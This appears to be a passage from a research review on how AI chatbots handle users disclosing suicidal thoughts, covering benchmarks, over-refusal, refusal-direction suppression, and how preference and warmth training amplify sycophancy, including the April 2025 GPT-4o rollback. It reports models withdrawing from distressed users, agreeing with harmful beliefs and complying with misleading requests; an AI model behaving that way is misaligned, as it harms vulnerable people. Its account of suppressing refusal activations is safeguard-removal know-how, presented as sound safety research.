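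AI judges then applied the criteria. Rein and colleagues compared them with three clinicians on 75 of the conversations, using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 between the judges and individual clinicians, and 0.64 among the clinicians themselves. The judges' higher score doesn't make them more expert, because a majority vote among three judges smooths out individual mistakes. It does suggest that using clinicians instead would not change the overall results. When the researchers calculated the recognition-action gap from the clinicians' own labels for these conversations, they got 38.0%, against 38.6% from the judges.

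One judge was a Meta model. Meta also made the three highest-scoring models and took a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. Rein and colleagues therefore rescored the replies with three new judges, none from Meta. Scores fell by 4.5 points on average, but the top five models kept their order.

Length is a more serious problem for the ranking, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model. After a statistical adjustment for length, it dropped from first place to seventh. The adjustment is probably too harsh, because a safety plan or a list of services takes up space. Still, 747 words is a lot to read for someone barely coping. Under the VERA-MH rules, a chatbot loses marks for presenting resources in an overwhelming way, so the same long reply could gain points on one benchmark and lose them on the other.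 The recognition-action gap depends much less on length. It was 36.5% among the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% among the longest quarter.

A high score is also only weak evidence that a clinician would approve of the reply as a whole. Clinicians said whether they would send each of 492 replies to the user. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and the ones they wouldn't send met 58.2%. The clinicians hardly agreed with each other about which replies they would send.

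Bentley and colleagues found more agreement with VERA-MH, whose questions are narrow and mostly call for a yes or no. On a similar measure of agreement, six clinicians scored 0.77 against one another, and the AI judge scored 0.81 against their consensus. But when two clinicians disagreed, most commonly one chose the best rating and the other the worst. The AI judges also missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' consensus ratings in the most harmful category, depending on the model. The researchers and all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and shared training may have made these clinicians more alike than clinicians elsewhere.

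Both benchmarks rely on invented users. In DistressBench, the user's second message is the same whatever the chatbot said first, so the chatbot's first reply can't calm the user or make matters worse. The simulated users in VERA-MH do react. Belli and colleagues told them to leave if the conversation was no longer useful to them, and many left in apparent frustration. But clinicians rated their way of communicating only "somewhat realistic", and some found them repetitive. Belli and colleagues have since increased the number of characters from 10 to 100, but warn that no number can capture the variety of real people.

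### Old models and missing outcomes

The tests show the same general pattern even though they use different cases, judges and scoring rules. Models have become good at avoiding obviously harmful replies and sounding sympathetic, but they do worse at asking about risk, giving specific help and responding to hints.

The exact figures may not apply to the models people use now. Kelly and colleagues searched for papers only up to December 2025, so their review covers chatbots from 2025 and earlier. Arnaiz-Rodriguez tested GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and also used it as the judge. The other four models in that study came out in 2025. Bentley and colleagues included GPT-4o, also a 2024 model. In May 2026, Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and DistressBench includes several models newer than these. Developers have released more models since.

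A newer version of a model may not be an improvement. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9% on DistressBench, 3.5 points below the previous version. On the conversations that both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 answered, Fable 5 scored 74.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 72.6%.

These scores also describe models rather than complete products. Belli and colleagues deliberately assessed only the chatbot's text, ignoring pop-ups and any referral to human staff. Rein and colleagues reached the models through a developer interface, not the apps that most people use. The benchmarks would therefore record an omission even if a banner, such as the one on Claude.ai, had shown the user a helpline.

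Studying real conversations would solve some of these problems. Stamatis and Hull (2026) examined more than 20,000 conversations with a chatbot built for mental health support, because it is unknown how simulated tests relate to real use. Both work for Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot. People who choose a mental health app may write differently from those who mention suicide to a general-purpose chatbot while asking for help with something else.

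None of the benchmarks measures what happens after the conversation, such as whether the person called the helpline, told a friend or felt worse the next morning. Clinicians' criteria are a reasonable substitute for measuring these outcomes, although the evidence behind them comes mostly from help given by people rather than models.

To measure how replies affect people, researchers would have to compare people who received different kinds of reply and contact them again later. Kelly and colleagues call for such follow-up studies in real or clinical settings. Suicide is rare enough that even a large study might record too few deaths to compare the groups, so researchers would probably have to track suicidal thoughts, attempts and contact with services over several months. They would also need a way to step in if a participant was in danger, and stepping in would change the help that person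 received.

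## Why do some models refuse to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts?

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who asks for dangerous information about suicide uses many of the same words as someone who says they want to die. A model that has learned to react to those words may turn both people away. If the woman in the earlier example had told a chatbot that she hoped she wouldn't wake up, it might have replied only that it couldn't help with this and that she should call a crisis line. She wouldn't have asked for anything yet, so the model would have been refusing to talk with her at all. This is close to over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

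### How withdrawal can hurt

Much of the evidence that withdrawal does harm comes from encounters between people. *How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses* reports interviews with 27 Australian women aged 18 to 24 about telling adults that they had self-harmed. Many described adults who avoided the subject, went silent or dismissed it, and such reactions could lead to more self-harm. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, interviewees who had received invalidating remarks when they asked for help were reluctant to ask again. Both studies rely on participants' own explanations of their behavior, and neither involved a chatbot's refusal.

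For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user felt shame when the model said it couldn't discuss something. Another became angry and sad, and said it was like "losing a friend". A professional thought a reply containing only a crisis number could make people feel the AI was "hanging up on them".

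The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so the advice was easier for him to follow. The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, because nobody can predict how someone in crisis will interpret what a model writes. Participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint. The examples came mostly from news stories and online complaints, which over-represent bad experiences, and not all of them concerned suicide.

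Participants rated the effects as worse over the first few hours than over days or months. That is a problem in a suicidal crisis, when the next few hours may be the most dangerous.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) proposed the name "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a chatbot can cause by suddenly cutting off a conversation for safety reasons. The paper argues by analogy with therapy, where ending treatment without a transition counts as abandonment. It accepts that a chatbot is not a therapist and offers no new data, so its account of how the harm occurs is a hypothesis.

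A model can also withdraw gradually without refusing. Judd, Vaz and colleagues recruited 43 mental health professionals and trainees to test OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 2025). The participants played fictional clients who revealed a new risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or past self-injury, in each of seven messages. After each reply, they recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a particular service and invited the client to say more.

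Nearly all of the 829 replies showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 14% invited the client to keep talking. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the seventh message disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the estimate for the same disclosure in the first message. Yet the model became more likely to name the risk over the same seven messages, so a failure to recognize the danger doesn't explain the drop in invitations.

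Clinicians recommend the opposite. Judd and colleagues cite a review of almost 50 years of trials, in which treatments that directly addressed suicide consistently worked better than those that avoided the subject. Their own experiment tested only one model, from 2025. Each message both added a risk factor and made the conversation longer, so they can't tell which of the two made the model withdraw. They also measured only what the model wrote, and nobody in real distress read it.

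### Eight models and two kinds of help

In *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues investigated why models refuse and whether getting them to engage makes their replies safer. They gave eight models three sets of real posts: 1,504 from a Reddit community for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a collection of social media posts about self-harm, and 243 from X that human annotators had marked as self-harm.

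Every model answered each post under four conditions: the post alone, with a label, with a protocol written with clinicians, or with both. This two-by-two design separates the effect of telling a model what a post is about from the effect of telling it how to reply.

A classifier labeled the Reddit posts by looking for themes from the psychological theory mentioned earlier, such as loneliness and feeling like a burden to others. For the other two sets, the label indicated only that human annotators had found self-harm in the post.

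The protocol sets out three levels of concern. At the crisis level, the model should say plainly that it is worried, acknowledge the person's distress, and give emergency and crisis-line numbers. It should then encourage the person to contact someone who can be with them, and ask whether they are safe right now. The reply has to fit in about 150 words, without general advice or coping exercises. At the elevated level, the model asks directly about thoughts of suicide and may suggest one short coping step. At the standard level, it gives ordinary, empathetic help. *DistressBench* gives credit for practical steps to reduce distress, which this protocol rules out at the crisis level, so clinicians evidently differ about what a good crisis reply contains.

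Goel and colleagues counted three kinds of reply as refusals: saying that the model can't help, referring the person to someone else without responding to what they wrote, and offering sympathy so generic that it would suit almost any post. They measured risk separately with 29 yes-or-no questions about missed signs of danger, stigma, inaccurate information, agreement with harmful beliefs, and unjustified certainty. A single "yes" made a reply risky, so a wrong web address counted as much as a missed suicide risk.

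GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, made both judgments without knowing which model had written the reply or under which condition. The results for the Reddit posts, as percentages of replies, were:

| Model | Refusals, post alone | Risky replies, post alone | Risky replies with label | Risky replies with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 |
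| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3 | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 3.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7 | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 |

Only Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused often. Both are small, and the Llama model dates from 2024. Even before any intervention, a low refusal rate did not mean that a model's replies were safe. MedGemma, which Google built for medical uses, hardly ever refused but gave the largest number of risky replies.

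### The label and the protocol

The label made some models refuse less often. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on the Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. The share of replies in which Phi-4-mini told users outright that it couldn't help fell from 9.2% to 1.9%, but its total refusals fell only from 21.5% to 18.6%, because it still gave many generic or hand-off replies, which also counted as refusals.

Risk, by contrast, rose significantly in four of the eight models on the Reddit posts and fell significantly in none. The increase came almost entirely from replies that overlooked signs of danger, which seems odd because the researchers had just pointed out those signs. The wording of the instructions may be partly responsible. Models that received the label were also told not to mention it explicitly, and some may have avoided the subject of suicide as a result. The instructions with the protocol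 contained a similar warning but also specified what to say about the danger.

On the other two sets, the label made MedGemma's replies safer, but it raised Gemma-3-27B's risk on the X posts from 24.3% to 67.4%, mainly because replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The errors Goel and colleagues found with the label included irrelevant or unreliable support services and advice to escalate when the post didn't call for it.

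The protocol alone significantly lowered risk in 22 of the 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts). The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and Gemini-3.8-Flash, both on the X posts. Adding the label to the protocol lowered risk in all 24. It also reduced Phi-4-mini's refusal rate on the Reddit posts from 10.7% with the protocol alone to 0.7%. The label gave each model the level of concern, which the model had to choose itself when it had only the protocol.

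Part of this improvement was inevitable because the protocol tells models to address the danger, name suitable services and avoid unjustified promises, and the checklist penalises replies that fail at much the same things. The experiment therefore shows that even small models can follow a clinician's instructions well in a single reply. It can't show that people in crisis would be better off, and it didn't test whether models would keep following the protocol in a longer exchange.

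### The refusal direction

As a language model processes a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Researchers call these numbers activations. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that they could control refusals in many chat models through a single pattern in the activations, which they called the refusal direction. To find it, a researcher gives the model many harmful requests and many harmless ones, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts:

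refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

In a model with only two numbers in its list, harmful requests might average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so the direction runs entirely along the first number. A new message that produces (3, 6) has a score of 3 on it. To suppress the direction, the researcher removes that part of the activity, leaving (0, 6). Real models have thousands of numbers in each list, but the arithmetic is the same.

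Goel and colleagues built the direction for six open models from 255 harmful and 255 harmless requests. They had removed every request that mentioned suicide or self-harm, and they used none of the posts. If the direction could still predict which posts a model refused, the model was probably reusing a general mechanism for turning down harmful requests.

In the two models that refused most, the score could help tell refused posts from those the model engaged with. When a post that Llama-3.1-8B openly refused was compared with one it engaged with, the refused post had the higher score 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the set. For Phi-4-mini the figure was 73% to 90%, and chance would give 50%. The other four models refused too few posts for a firm test, and the results for gpt-oss-20b were inconsistent. Goel and colleagues point out that these findings don't prove that a model mistakes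 a disclosure for a harmful request, but the findings do suggest that the two can trigger the same response.

### Suppressing refusals made replies worse

Next, they suppressed the direction in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They used every post that each model had originally refused, plus an equal number that it had engaged with, so refusals were more common here than in the full sets. The results for Phi-4-mini on 646 Reddit posts, again in percentages, were:

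| Condition | Refusals | Replies that named the suicide risk | Risky replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 35.3 | 49.8 | 44.7 |
| Refusal direction suppressed | 18.6 | 38.4 | 71.4 |
| Random direction suppressed | 31.4 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
| Label and protocol | 1.7 | 100.0 | 2.9 |
| Label and protocol, with part of the refusal direction restored | 10.5 | 99.8 | 3.7 |

The unmodified model gave about 289 risky replies to these posts. Suppressing the refusal direction cut refusals by about half but raised the number of risky replies to about 461. With the label and the protocol, the model refused almost nobody and gave only about 19 risky replies. Suppressing a random direction changed little, so the increase in risky replies didn't come simply from interfering with the model.

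Suppression increased the share of risky replies in five of the six comparisons, which covered both models on all three sets of posts. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B on the X posts, the share stayed at 21.7%. Goel and colleagues didn't test these shares for statistical significance, but the average number of problems per reply rose significantly in the same five comparisons.

A reply can engage with someone's problems and still ignore the danger they are in. After the refusal direction was suppressed, both models named the risk of suicide or self-harm less often on every set. The direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it may carry some of the model's information about danger as well as its tendency to refuse, and suppressing it might weaken both.

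For the last row of the table, the researchers measured how far the label and protocol had moved Phi-4-mini's activity along the refusal direction, then moved it back by the same amount. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but risky replies barely increased. The protocol must therefore have improved the replies in some way that doesn't depend on this direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same reversal didn't bring the refusals back at all, so the protocol probably also reduced that model's refusals in some other way.

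Whether a model engages is thus separate from how well it engages. A developer who counted only refusals would have judged the suppressed version of Phi-4-mini better than the original, even though more of its replies were risky.

### Different kinds of refusal

A single direction can't account for every refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three small open models. These included refusals of harmful requests, requests for professional advice, unclear questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions overlapped but were clearly distinct. When the researchers suppressed the direction for harmful requests, the models still refused many requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities.

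This may explain one of the Phi-4-mini results. Suppression cut the model's open refusals from 19.7% to 0.5%, but 18.6% of its replies still counted as refusals, nearly all of them hand-offs or generic sympathy. When a model tells someone in distress to see a professional, it may be drawing partly on what it learned about medical or legal advice, which a direction built from harmful requests would only partly capture.

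Joad and colleagues also tried strengthening each direction instead of suppressing it. Whichever direction they strengthened, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose at nearly the same rate, until the models refused almost everything. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal, such as whether the model cited its policies or said it didn't understand. This method is therefore too blunt to help the woman in the example, because making a model more open to her disclosure would also make it more open to dangerous requests.

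### How models represent self-harm

A better solution would be for the model to recognise a disclosure and respond to it differently from a harmful request. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) examined whether four small open models contain the information needed for this. The largest had 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). At every layer, they trained a simple statistical classifier to tell self-harm posts from other posts using only the model's activations. The posts came from two of the collections that Goel and colleagues used.

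The information was present, most clearly 93% to 97% of the way through the network. At its best layer, the test scored a self-harm post higher than another post 92% to 97% of the time on the general social media collection, but only 70% to 82% of the time on the X posts. The posts it missed were mostly figurative or referred to the news or popular culture. Its false alarms included mental health campaigns and descriptions of someone else's crisis. A system that relied on this signal could miss people who hint at their distress and misread people who are worried about a friend.

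Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also built a direction for self-harm at each layer, in the same way as the refusal direction. It changed a lot between the early and late layers, so a developer couldn't find it once and use it throughout the network. Goel and colleagues could predict refusals from the middle layers, but this doesn't establish that models refuse before they represent what a post is about. The two studies used different models, and in one of Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros's four, the self-harm direction separated the general social media posts best at the middle layer.

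A model can also have the information and not use it. In an exploratory analysis, Goel and colleagues traced which internal concepts had influenced 20 inattentive replies from three very small models. Concepts related to suicide or distress were active, but concepts related to hedging, apologies or a stock letter of support influenced the replies more. This resembles the recognition-action gap in *DistressBench*. Twenty replies are too few to establish a cause, and the researchers had to use a substitute to analyse one of the models.

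### Larger and newer models

Researchers can suppress a direction only in models whose internal activity they can access, and they need enough refusals to study. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B met both conditions, but most people use much larger models whose internal activity outsiders can't access. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the newest commercial model in the experiment, refused at most 1.2% of the posts in any set when it received them alone. That is surprising given Google's rule that Gemini should redirect users whose prompts very probably involve self-harm. The redirection may happen in Google's app, but Goel and colleagues used a developer interface.

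The experiment also differed from ordinary use. Each model received one public post and instructions to respond to it, rather than a message from a user in the middle of a conversation. Real users can push back or leave when a model refuses.

For the newer commercial models, refusing to engage may no longer be the main problem. Gemini-3.8-Flash gave risky replies to 17.8% of the Reddit posts but refused to engage with only 0.4%, so nearly all of its risky replies came when it engaged.

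## How can training for helpfulness and warmth lead a model to give in to a distressed user?

Training a model to refuse less often may also make it more likely to give in to users. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) acknowledges that models trained to be more helpful and responsive may also lean towards harmful behaviour, such as sharing dangerous information. Models trained too heavily towards harmlessness tend to withhold information even when a request is harmless. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals because it gave safe, helpful answers to ambiguous prompts. It said that safeguards against truly harmful content remained strong, but gave no figure for them.

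Training can encourage both harmful compliance and what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests. In the earlier example, the model might comply by writing the note the woman asks for. It might also be sycophantic and agree that her family would be better off without her.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

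The reward model described earlier assumes that the odds of a judge preferring reply A to reply B are e^r(A) to e^r(B), where r is a reply's score. The earlier formula for the judge's choice follows from this assumption and depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Suppose two equally fluent replies respond to the woman's remark about her family, one agreeing with it and the other gently disputing it. In this invented example, agreement adds 0.8 to a reply's score and candid correction adds 0.5. The difference is 0.3, so the agreeable reply wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or about 57%, of comparisons.

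Reinforcement learning can turn this slight lean into a strong one. The usual method maximises the average score, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain, the ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(β × score), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With only two replies, the rescaling cancels out:

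new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score difference)

If the starting model agrees half the time and the difference is 0.3, the results are:

| Strength of training (β) | Replies that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 95% |

The judges' preference is the same in every row. If they had favoured correction by 0.3 instead, the strongest training would have cut agreement to 5%. The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed only 1% of the time, training with β at 5 would raise that to only 4%.

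Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake or to replies that correct it. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 replies of each kind. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. Training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scores agreement higher.

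### Do people prefer agreeable replies?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that judges were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic reply over a correct one.

Agreement is often appropriate, however, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three collections of human judgments. In the collection Anthropic released in 2022, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, and the rest were tied. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time, close to the 57% in the invented example. In a collection designed to capture the values of people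 in five countries, it won only 52% of the time.

Much of this lean came from cases where the user had a point, but the exceptions include some of the cases most like the woman's. When users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on replies, made mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters, voters preferred the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In the five-country collection, raters preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims by 2.3 points. The lean depends on who judges the replies and what the developer asks them to consider.

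Replacing human judges with AI models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta had Claude Opus write grading instructions for various values without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The researchers then used such instructions to train copies of a small Llama model, each to promote one of 20 values or its opposite. Copies trained to promote a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to promote the opposite. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 percentage points. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Even so, a developer who asks an AI judge to reward supportive replies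 to distressed users could get more agreement than intended.

A user's manner also affects how often models agree with them. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 34.2% of replies when the user seemed closed to disagreement, but 14.0% when the user seemed very open to it. Someone in despair may also seem closed to disagreement. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for the older GPT-4o mini. Stored memories could therefore help a model detect that a user is at risk while also making it more likely to agree with her.

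### Training models to be warmer

Developers can also train a model directly on examples of warm replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else such training changes. They used five models from 2024: two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Developers have since released much newer models, so the exact error rates are out of date.

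The researchers sampled 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style. According to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o had to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend and validate the user's feelings, without changing any facts. They then trained each of the five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

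Next, Ibrahim and colleagues asked the original and warm versions the same questions: 500 each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors on all four tasks, with average increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. These averages are all below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

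The researchers also added a sentence or two to the questions to see whether the user's situation mattered.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A remark that the stakes were high or low | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

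The comparable gap on plain questions was 6.8 points for the combination in the last row. Anger and happiness made no significant difference on their own, so sadness seems to have had a particular effect. In the paper's illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only slightly, to 7.0 points. To test whether any extra training would also increase errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The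 cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The researchers also used a system prompt to ask three of the original models to be warm, without any training. This could also reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The warm models still refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals. So the experiment is evidence that warmth training can make a model agree with mistaken beliefs, but not that it makes a model provide dangerous information. Applying the result to the woman also requires some extrapolation, because the test questions had clear answers and no answer key can settle whether her family would be better off without her. However, Ibrahim and colleagues also report early signs of excessive agreement in personal advice.

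### Later tests of the warmth effect

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that warmth was not the main cause. They trained three small models on conversations from the same public source, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. The original replies did about as much damage as the warm ones, and sometimes more. For example, the Llama model lost 9 points on common misconceptions with both sets of replies. They attribute the declines to a mismatch between the conversations used for training and the questions used for testing.

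This conflicts with the cold-training result, possibly because the experiments differed. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of only their larger models, while Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and nearly ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose more from any additional training. The newer result therefore weakens the case against warmth most clearly for small models.

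Shi and colleagues also found a loss that was harder to attribute to the mismatch. When they trained on data closer to the test questions, most of the other losses shrank or disappeared, but all three warm models did worse on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives in a neutral setting. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, Qwen's from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%. A standard test of sycophancy showed no such decline.

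Their findings on emotion also complicate the earlier result about sadness. Adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions raised honesty scores by 5 to 24 points in all six model versions they tested. But accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six, and the original Llama model sometimes responded to an emotional medical question with crisis resources instead of an answer. Distress can evidently make a model more cautious as well as more likely to agree.

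Another experiment partly supports the link between an agreeable manner and sycophancy. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 13 models played characters with different personalities. Nine were significantly more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters. The other four, including one that was sycophantic whatever character it played, showed no such increase.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

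In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, completing the rollout by April 25, but then withdrew it because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

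OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each weighted differently. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a signal can reverse the outcome, as a second invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores correction 0.4 points above agreement, while user ratings score agreement 0.6 points above correction. At half weight, the ratings add 0.3 points to agreement, so correction still leads by 0.1. At full weight, agreement leads by 0.2, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the model's tendency to agree.

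OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Its safety tests focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, although they also covered questions about topics such as suicide. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

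Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to allow behaviour problems to block a launch, even when user trials looked good.

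OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the user ratings while keeping the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The episode is stronger evidence that user satisfaction can hide the problem, since people in the trial liked a version that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### Could poor recognition be the real cause?

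A model may also give in because it hasn't recognised that the user is in danger. Judd and colleagues found that recognition depended heavily on what the user disclosed. They estimated an 85% chance that their model would acknowledge the risk in its first reply when the user mentioned past self-injury, but only a 27% chance when the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. Recognition also varies between models. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) reports that Phi-4-mini recognised suicide risk in 50% of cases, compared with 96 to 98% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Poor recognition could explain many of Phi-4-mini's failures, but it is a less convincing explanation for Gemini's.

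Telling models about the danger did not reliably make their replies safer in tests by Goel and colleagues, which suggests that failing to recognise danger is not the whole problem. *DistressBench* also shows a recognition-action gap, in which models identify a crisis but leave out help. Neither result proves that the models were sycophantic, though. A model could recognise the danger and still lack a good pattern to follow, which would explain why the clinicians' protocol worked so well.

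Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models give false information because they lack knowledge or because they tend to comply, though not in conversations about distress. They asked five older models to write misleading advice that treated the brand and generic names of one medicine as two different drugs. The models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still complied with all 50 requests.

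When the researchers told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When the researchers also told them to recall the facts about the drugs first, both models rejected 47 and gave the correct reason. This suggests that many of the failures came from a tendency to comply, and that the models also needed a prompt to use what they knew.

Researchers could run a similar test with conversations about suicide. They would first ask the model separately whether the user was at risk, then change one feature of the conversation at a time. The two explanations predict different results:

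| Change to the conversation | If the model misses the risk | If the model leans towards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher states that the user is at risk | Far fewer failures | Little change |
| The user becomes more insistent, with the same signs of risk | Little change | More failures |
| The researcher gives the model permission to disagree or decline | Little change | Fewer failures |

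The existing evidence fits the right-hand column better, but it comes from different settings. Goel and colleagues made the first change with real posts about suicide, although their instruction not to mention the label may have affected the replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of open and closed users resembles the second change, and Chen and colleagues' experiment resembles the third, but neither concerned suicidal users. Both causes could also operate in the same conversation. A model might fail to connect the note about the cat with the woman's disclosure, then give in when she objects to a question about it.

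### Warmth without agreement

Someone in crisis needs warmth, and the previous section described how a cold or abrupt response can hurt. But a reply can be warm without agreeing with everything the person believes or doing everything they ask. The model could tell the woman that it is sorry she has been carrying this since the spring, say that it doubts her family would be better off without her, and ask whether she is thinking about suicide. A model can also give in without being warm, for example by writing the note and saying nothing else.

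*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes a patient who fears catching a serious illness from a door handle. A sycophantic model may treat the fear as reasonable, list unlikely ways it could come true and offer soothing words. Those words can feel kind and still strengthen the belief that treatment is meant to change. A skilled clinician instead helps the patient discover that what they fear does not happen.

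Good care also includes some agreement. If the woman says that losing her job has been exhausting, the model has no reason to dispute it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification.

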